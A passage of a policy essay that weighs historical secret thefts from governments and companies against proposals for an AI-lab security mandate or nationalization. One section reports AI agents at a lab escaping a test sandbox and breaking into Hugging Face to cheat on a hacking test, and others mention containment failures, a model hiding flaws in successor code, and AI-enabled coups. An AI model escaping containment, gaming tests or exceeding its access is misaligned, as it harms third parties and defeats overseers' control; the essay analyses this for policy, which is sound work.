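Fifty years later the government was still struggling to protect its weapons laboratories. In 1995 the CIA obtained a Chinese document, dated 1988, that contained classified details of the W88, then America's most advanced nuclear warhead. China had held the information for about seven years before the US government noticed. Investigators never established who had leaked it. They suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, but prosecutors never charged him with giving China the design. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data. He had copied weapons files from a secure network to an open one in 1993 and 1994, which the laboratory discovered only in 1999.

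In 1999 a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, chaired by former Senator Warren Rudman, published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. It described laboratories whose scientists treated security as a nuisance, and a Department of Energy in which nobody was clearly responsible for it. Critics had been reporting the same faults for decades, and the panel concluded that the department could not reform itself. Congress responded by creating a separate agency to run the weapons programme. Even so, in 2006 police at a mobile home in Los Alamos came across classified documents that a subcontractor's archivist had taken from the laboratory. People now make very similar complaints about AI labs, but the government already owned the laboratories the panel criticised.

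Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems at an NSA site in Hawaii, started copying secret files in the summer of 2012. The House intelligence committee later estimated that he removed about 1.5 million documents, though journalists have disputed parts of its account. The NSA did not know what it had lost when newspapers began publishing the material in June 2013. Snowden's administrator access let him reach files unrelated to his work, and officials later told reporters that the site had not yet installed the agency's newest software for catching leakers. The NSA promised stricter controls, but in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that it had still not properly carried out several of them, including a cut in the number of people with administrator access.

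The NSA also lost some of its hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish them, and in May 2017 attackers used one to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The tools appeared to date from 2013, so the thieves may have had them for about three years. The public still does not know how the tools got out. Around the same time, investigators discovered that Harold Martin, another contractor, had been taking secret material home for up to 20 years and had about 50 terabytes of data there. Prosecutors have not publicly tied him to the Shadow Brokers, but he could not have taken so much for so long if anyone had seriously checked what he carried out.

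The CIA suffered a similar loss in April 2016, when Joshua Schulte, one of its programmers, copied a large collection of hacking tools. The agency learned of the theft when WikiLeaks began publishing the tools in March 2017. An internal task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The larger figure is equivalent to 34 copies of a one-terabyte AI model. The task force found that programmers shared administrator passwords, that there were no effective controls on removable drives, and that the system did not monitor user activity. It also admitted that if a foreign state had stolen the tools without publishing them, the CIA might never have known.

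Hackers whom American officials linked to China stole background files on 21.5 million people, including applicants for security clearances, from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. They got in with a contractor's stolen password in May 2014. Later that month the agency expelled a different intruder it had been watching, but it did not find these hackers until April 2015. According to a House oversight committee inquiry, the agency had not required multi-factor login widely enough, despite years of warnings from its inspector general.

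Those personnel files would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to pressure. An AI lab that vets its staff thoroughly will accumulate similar files, so a security mandate should require it to guard them almost as closely as its model weights.

### Secrets companies lost

Between 2008 and 2014 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman based in Canada, helped Chinese military hackers steal American aircraft data by telling them which people to target and which files to take. The hackers reported taking about 630,000 files (about 65 gigabytes) on the C-17 transport plane from Boeing, and moving around inside the network and through computers abroad to avoid detection. Boeing's monitoring evidently did not stop them. A cap on outgoing data would have helped only a little. Under the cap of 5 gigabytes a day used earlier to show how a very large model could be protected, the hackers could have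 taken all the files in 13 days.

In 2016 a hacker spent several months inside the network of an Australian aerospace firm with about 50 employees and took roughly 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 fighter and other military aircraft. Australia's signals intelligence agency discovered the theft and alerted the firm, which had one person managing its computers and had left default passwords in place.

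Insiders have stolen defence technology too. According to the US Department of Justice, Chenguang Gong took more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company that was developing ways to detect missile launches and to help American fighters evade heat-seeking missiles. He pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets and received 46 months in prison.

In May 2023 hackers linked to China began reading email in Microsoft's online service. They forged logins with a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's servers use to confirm that a login is genuine. They entered accounts at 22 organisations and copied about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, judged in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The key dated from 2016 and should have been retired, but Microsoft had stopped replacing such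 keys by hand in 2021, after doing so caused a major outage, and had not automated the process. A separate flaw let the key, which was intended for consumer accounts, open government ones. Microsoft never established how the hackers obtained it.

The State Department caught the intrusion after about a month, using an alert its analysts had written and the detailed logs the alert needed, which the department had paid extra for. This is one of the better results for a state body in these cases, though the failure was Microsoft's and the department was its customer.

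The board also found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google had rebuilt much of its login system after Operation Aurora, a Chinese campaign that stole from Google and other American technology companies in 2009. Private companies with similar businesses and enemies were protected quite differently.

Russian hackers stole Microsoft executives' emails after guessing the password of an old test account that had no multi-factor login. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness cites the theft as a sign that companies can't withstand states on their own. But Microsoft had neglected a basic precaution, so the theft is weak evidence of how well a company can protect its secrets when it tries.

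### The engineer at Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets is the one Aschenbrenner cited, by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes how he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. By the trial, prosecutors had evidence that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival could use these plans to train models, but they were not a finished model.

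Google was not negligent. The indictment lists guards, multi-factor login, logs of file transfers, limits on network access from China, and an alert for anyone whose badge and login appeared in different places. Only staff who needed the sensitive files for their work could open them, and Ding was one of them. Converting the files to PDFs helped him avoid immediate detection. On some days when he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office so that he would seem to be at work.

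In early December 2023 Google detected a new upload by Ding. He told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as chief executive of his own AI company. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of them 19 months old. Google already had this evidence, and a rule requiring a search of an employee's whole history after any suspicious upload would have revealed the thefts three weeks sooner. Google could have found them in 2022 only with a system that recognized the copied text after he had changed its format.

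In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent scheme in Shanghai, but the judge thought the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

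On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

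On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, along with the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies investing in Ding's company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

### Which companies had to follow security rules

Several of these companies were already under binding security rules, but the rules often missed the weak point.

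| Company | Was it under binding security rules? | How they applied to the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Yes, for classified work | The Pentagon's general rule for protecting unclassified technical data came only in November 2013 |
| Australian aerospace firm | Yes, American export controls | They restricted who could receive the data, but the firm still had default passwords |
| Gong's employer | Very probably, as a developer of military technology for the government | Unclear |
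| Microsoft | Yes, for cloud services it sold to federal agencies | The key came from its system for consumer accounts |
| Google | No security mandate for its AI secrets | Google chose its own safeguards |

The Microsoft case is the most useful warning for a security mandate. If a law protected the building where a lab kept its weights, but an engineer's office account could approve new software for that building, a spy could start with the account, where the rules were weaker. A mandate therefore has to cover every system and supplier that could give someone access to the weights, even those that don't hold a copy.

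### Thefts from AI labs

Two well-known leaks of model weights involved people who had legitimate copies. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. These leaks did not require a foreign intelligence service, though neither model was a frontier lab's best.

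There is no public evidence that the known break-ins at leading labs led to the theft of frontier weights. The 2023 intruder at OpenAI read internal messages about how its researchers design models. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, later broke into the company with help from one of Anthropic's models, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Entering a company's systems falls far short of copying a frontier model, but RAND assigns a hundred people to a standard state operation, so a break-in by three suggests that the company's defences may not stop a state. Code also leaked from Anthropic in the spring, and Lohn told Congress's China commission that it included a routine for corrupting models that try to copy the company's product.

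Gladstone's sources claimed that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but there is much less public evidence of this. Alper wrote in the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (autumn 2026) that few cases of weight theft were known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". China may have little need to steal weights, or it may be stealing them undetected.

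Representative Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. At the end of September he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about their defences and about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click, and that no country's security had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

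The companies did not immediately answer Alper's request for comment, and no public reply to Khanna is known. They have reasons to stay quiet, since an admission could alarm customers and show attackers which of their methods the lab had noticed. As a member of the minority, Khanna can't force them to answer, but Democrats take control of the House in January. If the new House keeps the committee, its chair could demand the records. The most useful records would show how far each intruder got and who noticed the intrusion. A count of attempts alone would be hard to interpret, because a lab with poor monitoring would report fewer.

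### Why counting losses misleads

In most of these cases the custodian learned of the theft from someone else or from the thief's own publicity. Codebreakers exposed Fuchs, WikiLeaks announced the CIA's loss, an intelligence agency alerted the Australian firm, and Google began its full search after Ding appeared on a stage in Beijing. Only the personnel agency found its intruders itself. Publicity is unlikely to reveal the theft of a model, because a state that copied one for its own researchers would have no reason to announce it and would probably keep it off any service where an American engineer might recognize its answers. The short list of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that the labs are secure.

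Successes are just as hard to count. Lockheed, a private company working under strict government rules, built the F-117 stealth aircraft, which first flew in 1981, and the public did not see a picture of it until 1988. During the Second World War, Britain kept Germany from learning that it was reading German ciphers, but John Cairncross, who worked at the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, was passing decrypted messages to Moscow.

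Private scientists sometimes kept secrets when no law required it. Situational Awareness recalls how the physicist Leo Szilard campaigned for secrecy in nuclear research before the government imposed it, against colleagues who thought it had no place in science. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's team at Columbia, a private university, withheld measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists concluded from their own measurements that it would not, and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to get. Historians disagree about how much the reliance on heavy water slowed them. We know about the episode only because the German scientists' records became available after the war.

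State secrets also attract stronger attacks. Suppose an intelligence agency faces 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, while a company faces two, each with a 5 percent chance. The agency has about an 18 percent chance of losing a secret in a year, and the company about 10 percent. The company's record looks better even though each attack on it is five times as likely to succeed. If a rival state targeted the company and raised the number of attempts to 20 a year, the company's annual risk would be 64 percent.

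The state's failures don't prove that private custody is safer, mainly because the NSA and the CIA were guarding secrets that every hostile service wanted, while until recently most technology companies held secrets that fewer of those services would spend heavily to steal. As AI models become more valuable, the labs will face attacks more like those on the agencies, so a lab's lack of past incidents will be a poor guide to its future security. The same would be true of a nationalized lab.

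The old cases also predate current methods of theft and defence. Fuchs carried papers to a courier, and nobody in 1945 had to guard a file that a thief could copy from overseas. Defenders now have better tools for vetting and monitoring, but attackers have AI. Lohn described a Chinese attacker who used about 20 AI models, each with a different job, against real victims. The methods were ordinary, but the models could try a great many of them. Companies usually rely on several imperfect defences and assume that an intruder will miss the gaps. That assumption is less safe against a system that searches for gaps continuously.

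### Ownership or practice

Both state and private custodians have failed at basic security. The federal personnel agency lacked multi-factor login on important systems, Microsoft lacked it on an old test account, and the Australian firm still used default passwords. According to Lohn, most major past intrusions came from lapses like these, which take little ingenuity to fix. Such lapses are also easy for an inspector to find.

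Several insiders had access to far more than their jobs required. Snowden and Schulte benefited from administrator privileges, and Lee could move files from a secure network to an open one. Compartments work only if they also restrict system administrators. Ding is a harder case because the company had good reason to let him see much of what he stole. Monitoring matters more against someone like him, and a lab has to assume that he will disguise what he copies.

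The monitoring failures don't divide along state and private lines either. The CIA wasn't recording what users did on the system it lost data from, while Google kept such records but didn't search them in time. The State Department made better use of Microsoft's logs than Microsoft did. If ownership were the main cause, we would expect state bodies to resemble one another more and the large cloud companies to have been equally exposed.

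Ownership does seem to be connected with the penalties. Schulte received 40 years, partly for unrelated crimes, and Martin received nine, while Ding received less than one. Someone thinking of selling a lab's secrets will notice the difference. But it comes mainly from the law on classified information, and without buying a lab, Congress could set much heavier penalties for stealing frontier models. It could also stop requiring prosecutors to prove that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government, the point on which the espionage case against Ding failed.

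The state's clearest advantage in these cases is counterintelligence. In both, an intelligence service exposed a thief inside another organisation. No employer could have found Fuchs by deciphering Soviet telegrams, and the small Australian firm would probably not have found its intruder alone. This suggests that labs need the state's help, but gives little reason to think the state must own them.

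Ownership may still matter. These cases are famous failures, chosen because someone investigated them, so they can't show how often well-run state bodies defeat attacks that a company would have missed. They mainly undermine the confident claim that government custody is safe. Advocates of nationalization have to show that the government would run the lab like its best programmes, and advocates of mandatory standards have to show that labs would do more than Microsoft did.

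### What comparison would settle it

The best comparison would have one government team make the same attacks on state-owned and private sites that hold similar secrets and follow similar rules. The team could start at each site with an ordinary employee's account, as Ding did, and record how long it took to reach protected files and whether anyone noticed.

If the team counted only successful break-ins, it would need about 200 tests on each side to tell a 20 percent success rate from a 10 percent one with the usual statistical confidence. With ten state sites and ten private ones, each tested once a year, that would take 20 years. The time to detection and the amount of data copied would show a difference sooner, because testers can take measurements even when an attack fails.

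Britain may already have evidence on whether the state or contractors keep secrets better. Contractors ran its Atomic Weapons Establishment until July 2021, when the Ministry of Defence took back direct control. The site, the secrets and most of the staff stayed the same. If the ministry ran similar security tests before and after the change, the results would be a better guide than spy cases, though they are almost certainly secret.

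Without waiting for Congress to choose between a mandate and a takeover, American officials could run the same test attack at a weapons laboratory and a volunteer AI lab, then repeat it after giving the AI lab a year of government help. If the gap between the two labs' results hardly narrowed, the argument for a takeover would be much stronger than the historical cases make it.

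## Other reasons for a takeover, and whether a mandate leads to one

If a security mandate protected models from theft about as well as state ownership would, people who wanted a takeover only to prevent theft could drop the idea. But many who called for public ownership in 2026 had other reasons, and a mandate does little to address most of those reasons. Some also worry that a mandate would make a takeover more likely.

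### The calls for public ownership in 2026

In a New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders accuses the companies of stealing the work of writers, artists and scientists by training models on it without permission or payment, but he doesn't mention foreign spies. He wants the public to share the wealth and help decide how the technology develops. He also fears that AI smarter than people could come to act independently.

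On 18 June, Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose the members from a list Congress draws up, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission wouldn't run the labs, so this is not nationalization in the sense used here. But with half the shares and half the seats on each board, the public side could block almost any decision.

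Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, goes further. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, treats control of it as a question of sovereignty, and would pay the owners nothing. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but his plan would need much more than that, because the Act doesn't transfer a company to the state and the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took.

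Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, has mostly predicted a takeover rather than asked for one. His warnings don't depend on a foreign state stealing a model. Early in the year he warned that Silicon Valley would cause a takeover by threatening everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the armed forces, according to Futurism. In June he said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026). By September he was arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had started to talk about government intervention because it might shift their legal liabilities, for example over copyright (Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026)).

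### Keeping thieves out and keeping a model in

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and they were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. LawAI recounts that they escaped and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The policy writer Anton Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that nobody had instructed them to attack, and that they did it to cheat on the test.

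This attack came from inside the lab, unlike a theft in which an outsider tries to take the weights out. An agent inside can attack another company without moving its weights, because it only has to send commands. A limit on outgoing data does little to stop this, because an intrusion that needs 50 megabytes of commands would use one percent of the 5-gigabyte daily cap in the earlier example.

Other security measures protect against both spies and a lab's own AI agents. A network with no outside connection keeps spies out and stops an agent from reaching Hugging Face. Giving each program as little access as possible also helps. But a lab could meet a standard written for stored weights and still test its agents on a machine connected to the internet. And a model that does a lab's research could do harm from inside the lab's network, for instance by hiding a flaw in the code for its successor.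 To guard against that, the lab has to check the model's work, which a standard against spies might not require.

A security mandate therefore helps somewhat with loss of control, but it could make matters worse if its secrecy rules shut out independent investigators. Leicht notes that people worried about AI safety were glad that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face attack. Many of them would have trusted an intelligence agency much less.

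State ownership would not obviously improve containment. LawAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures within a few weeks. The institute is a government body that specializes in testing dangerous models. Its failure shows that expert civil servants can make the same kind of mistake as companies, though one case can't show whether states contain models better or worse than companies do.

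The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also treats misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, as a danger inside the national security agencies. It cites a 1991 case in which a timing error made an American Patriot battery miss an incoming missile, and 28 soldiers died. Military ownership didn't prevent that failure, though it was an ordinary software fault rather than misalignment.

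A better argument for ownership is that private labs race one another, and a state that owned them could slow down. The labs are now asking for help slowing down. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

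Sacks may be right about some of the drawbacks, but Congress could make everything the labs proposed binding on private companies. It would need a second mandate, on containment and pace, which it could put in the same law as the first. A government that owned the only lab would have no commercial rival to race, but it might still race China and would have to enforce the limits against itself.

### Dangerous customers

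Guards and encrypted chips help protect a model from theft, but they don't stop a customer from asking it to help plan a cyberattack, because he already has access. A mandate addresses only misuse that follows theft. A lab can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can close suspicious accounts, but a thief can retrain his copy until it no longer refuses. Leicht points out that anyone can do the same with an open-weight model.

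Strict security also limits misuse indirectly, because a model on an isolated network has no public customers. Once the lab offers the model for sale, the risk of misuse returns, and the remedy is a rule about releases and customers. The government's order against Anthropic's Fable model in June showed that the state can restrict a private company's customers without buying the company. It also showed how easily the public can lose sight of such decisions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a classified threshold now determines which models the government previews.

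A state owner could turn away dangerous customers without going through a regulator. But it could do nothing about the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, which would become a larger part of the problem if American models became harder to get.

### Military access

A mandate has no bearing on whether a lab may refuse to work for the armed forces. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised that question, and policy analyst Dean Ball discussed it in a Hoover Institution interview, along with the use of AI in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label threatened Anthropic's own military contracts and, as another Hoover Institution discussion explained, would also prevent companies such as Microsoft from using Anthropic's services in their work for the Pentagon.

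A mandate makes military work easier for a lab that agrees to it, because cleared staff and approved buildings can handle classified material. But the lab can still refuse the work, which a nationalized lab could not do. Someone who believes a company should never be able to deny the military a decisive technology would therefore still have a reason to want a takeover, even if the mandate worked perfectly.

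A lab's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a weaker argument for a takeover when there are more labs, because the Pentagon needs only one capable lab that accepts. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, and when Anthropic refused the new terms in 2026, OpenAI signed a deal. The argument becomes serious if every leading lab refuses, or if the one that refuses is far ahead of the others.

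A company's refusal can also be a useful check on the state. The Toda Peace Institute observes that, without comprehensive legislation, federal procurement has become the main way of regulating advanced AI in practice. If the government owned the labs, an official who wanted to use a model for domestic surveillance would not have to negotiate a contract.

### Private power and public profits

A few executives decide how models answer questions that millions of people ask. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier calls the concentration of power, wealth and control among such people the most urgent risk from AI, though he disagrees sharply with Sanders about the remedy. A security mandate leaves these executives in control and may increase their power, because high fixed costs keep smaller competitors out and secrecy makes it harder for journalists and academics to learn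 what the companies are doing.

Public ownership would move the power to officials, which is an improvement only if voters can control them. People on the left also disagree about whether public ownership would help. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is a weapon for cheapening labour and concentrating power, and that a new owner would not change that.

A mandate doesn't share out any profits either, and it reduces them if a lab can no longer sell its best model. Sanders' plan would share them, but it is uncertain how much money it would raise. His office values the fund at $7 trillion, so a 5 percent annual dividend would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million Americans. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* puts half the equity of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion,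 which would reduce the same dividend to about $370 each. A lab that loses money has no profits to pay out, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay either amount.

The moral argument is also in dispute. Sanders thinks the public is owed a share because AI companies built their models on everyone's work. *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, replies that everyone builds on past inventions and that using them creates no debt. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the more practical argument that taxpayers who rescue the industry after a crash should get ownership in return. None of these arguments depends on whether China can break into a data centre.

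Interest in shares extends beyond the left. Reuters noted in June that Washington's $10 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel had grown to about $50 billion, and that Trump had said he should have asked for more. A government that wants returns like these may buy into the labs no matter how well they guard their weights.

A public stake could even weaken security. Larkfield, the imaginary lab described earlier, faced a $400 million bill for fixing a flaw. A fund that owned half of Larkfield would in effect bear $200 million of that, and politicians who had promised voters a dividend might prefer a lenient inspector. Kalash would therefore keep public shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights, and separate the state's role as shareholder from its role as regulator.

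In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer objects to all of these proposals. He argues that competing companies discover what works by trying many things, while officials who own or direct an industry have to pick winners, which leads companies to work on pleasing politicians. He cites Alfred Kahn, the economist who in the 1970s ran the federal board that set airline fares and routes. Kahn helped abolish the board after finding how thoroughly it protected the airlines.

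Thierer also fears for free speech. The Trump administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois, and he expects officials with similar power over AI companies to press them to change their models' answers.

Thierer's argument about speech is strong against government ownership and large public stakes. It applies much less to a security mandate, which can require a lab to guard its weights without regulating its model's answers. His argument about competition applies to mandates too, since he counts licensing and compliance rules among the things that stifle new ideas. But he pictures a market of thousands of entrepreneurs, which fits companies that build on AI models better than the few that can afford to train one at the frontier. He also accepts generally applicable regulations as an alternative to ownership.

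### How a mandate could lead to a takeover

A security mandate can make a takeover easier. An inspector who checks a lab's defences learns where the weights are, which engineers the lab can't do without and how the systems run. Officials who grant clearances can decide who works there. Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether an official's demand is reasonable. If a lab has already put its best models in one guarded building with a cleared staff, the state would mainly have to replace the people who give the orders.

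Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* describes how a takeover could happen gradually. In securitisation, as he uses the term, decisions about AI move from civilian and commercial hands to national security officials. At first the government has no legal power, but it lets the labs know it would like a say, and they agree because they fear something worse. When Anthropic wanted to widen access under Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations a powerful model, the government stopped it.

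The June executive order then makes the arrangement formal by giving the NSA a central part in deciding which models count as a national security matter and letting the government see them early. Leicht argues that officials who have four weeks with a model can hold it up by testing slowly, without having to ban it. He expects each new scare to produce an excessive order, then protests, then a milder order that stays in force. Information also becomes classified, so the intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to make decisions. He suspects that a president could use the export control laws and the Defense Production Act to turn a lab into something close to a government body quite quickly.

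Leicht includes model theft among the threats that drive the process. Officials will ask whether someone could steal a model from a private data centre, and an honest lab can only say that theft is unlikely, which an intelligence official may not accept.

How much a mandate adds to the danger of a takeover depends on who guards the lab. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Control Plane*, Aschenbrenner said that, at the very least, "intelligence agencies need to run security for these labs". An agency that controls the doors and passwords can lock out the owners. If the lab's own guards follow a standard and the state inspects their compliance, officials need the company's cooperation or a court order to get in. IFP's proposed government-owned data centres fall between the two. A lab that rented space there could keep the keys to its encrypted weights, so the government could switch the machines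 off but could not easily copy or use the model.

A security mandate may not lead to a takeover. American chemical plants, power companies and naval fuel plants have all operated under federal security rules for years without a general takeover. AI may be different because a government has more to gain from controlling it. But under the Fable order, the government got a lab to withdraw two models in an evening without any inspectors, which suggests that a lack of inspectors isn't what prevents a takeover. A takeover is hard because of the law, the cost and the need to keep the researchers. A mandate would add to what officials know but do much less to reduce those obstacles.

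On the soft nationalization view, state control of AI labs will grow through means that include security rules and clearances, with full ownership as a last resort. If that is right, a mandate that works increases state control but makes a complete takeover less likely.

### How a mandate could prevent one

If a foreign state steals a frontier model from a poorly protected lab, Congress and the president will be under great pressure to act, and the argument that the company had its chance will be persuasive. Something similar happened after the September 2001 attacks, when Congress took airport screening away from private companies that had done it under federal rules.

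A mandate can reduce that pressure by making a theft less likely. It also gives the lab a defense when an official says that its security isn't good enough, which an official can always say if there is no legal standard. The lab can show that it met the standard, and a judge can ask the official what has changed.

Whether a mandate makes a takeover more or less likely depends partly on how well it works. Suppose an unprotected lab has a 20 percent chance each year of having a model stolen, the government discovers half of such thefts, and it takes over the lab after three in ten of those discoveries. The yearly chance of a takeover following a theft is then 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3 percent. A good mandate might cut the risk of theft to 6 percent and, through better monitoring, raise the share of thefts discovered to nine in ten. The chance would then fall to 0.06 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 1.6 percent.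 In that case, the mandate makes a takeover less likely overall unless the knowledge and leverage it gives the government add more than about 1.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of one.

A weak mandate looks much worse. If it cuts the risk of theft only to 15 percent but reveals nine in ten thefts, the chance of a seizure rises to about 4 percent, even before counting the state's extra leverage. These figures are invented, but they suggest that people who fear nationalization should want either a strict mandate or none, rather than a weak one that exposes failures without preventing them.

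Even a strict security mandate removes only one pretext for a takeover, that a lab guards its weights poorly. The government acted against Fable because it feared that users could get around the safeguards, and against Anthropic in the spring because of a contract. A president who wants a lab for its profits or military uses can still find another reason to take it over.

### Concentrated power and its limits

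Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a few company executives or officials could gain sole control of AI powerful enough to help them seize a country. They might demand exclusive access "on security or productivity grounds". A badly designed security mandate could help them by reducing the number of people who can see what a model is doing and object to it.

Aschenbrenner and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, briefly discussed the same problem in the conversation that *Control Plane* quotes. Patel remarked that Microsoft's chief executive could already order his engineers to find secret flaws in Windows and break into the president's computer. Aschenbrenner answered that the government would shut the company down. That answer is reasonable for a private company, but if the government itself runs the most powerful AI, Congress and the courts have to stop an opponent with far more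 force at its disposal.

Under a mandate, a private company operates the model, and the state can inspect and stop it but can't use it without the company. This division of power works only if the security rules bind the chief executive as well as the staff. The rules should stop an executive from making a private copy, and should require a second person and a log so that no one can give the model secret instructions. That would make it much harder for an executive to misuse the model, and would also hinder a spy.

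The division also fails if the company and the government act together, so outsiders need some access too. Leicht wants civilian agencies to keep a role alongside the intelligence services, and he wants independent evaluators skilled enough that officials can't claim to be the only experts. He would protect whistleblowers, including those who work where labs and the military work together. He also mentions the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence but has no power to regulate. A similar body could investigate the next Hugging Face attack without gaining control over the labs.

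Congress could write further limits into the mandate. It could let officials use what they learn in inspections only for security, and bar them from using clearances or inspections to influence a model's answers or punish a lab for refusing a contract. It could also require them to publish as much of the standard as they safely can. Leicht thinks passing a bill quickly matters more than perfecting it, because laws written after a shock tend to give the executive more power. He cites the Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the September 2001 attacks.

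Courts would have to act earlier than they usually do. When the Supreme Court undid President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the owners got the same mills back. If a court undid the seizure of an AI lab, the lab might get back its buildings and its weights while the government kept a copy of the weights. A mandate should therefore forbid officials to copy or run a lab's model without a judge's prior approval. In an emergency, the judge would hold a secret hearing at short notice.

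Having several independent labs also limits what any one president or executive can do. If one lab gives in to an improper demand, its researchers can leave for another, and its rivals may have models good enough to detect what it is doing. But more labs give spies more targets, so a country that wants this protection against its own government has to pay for strong security at each lab.
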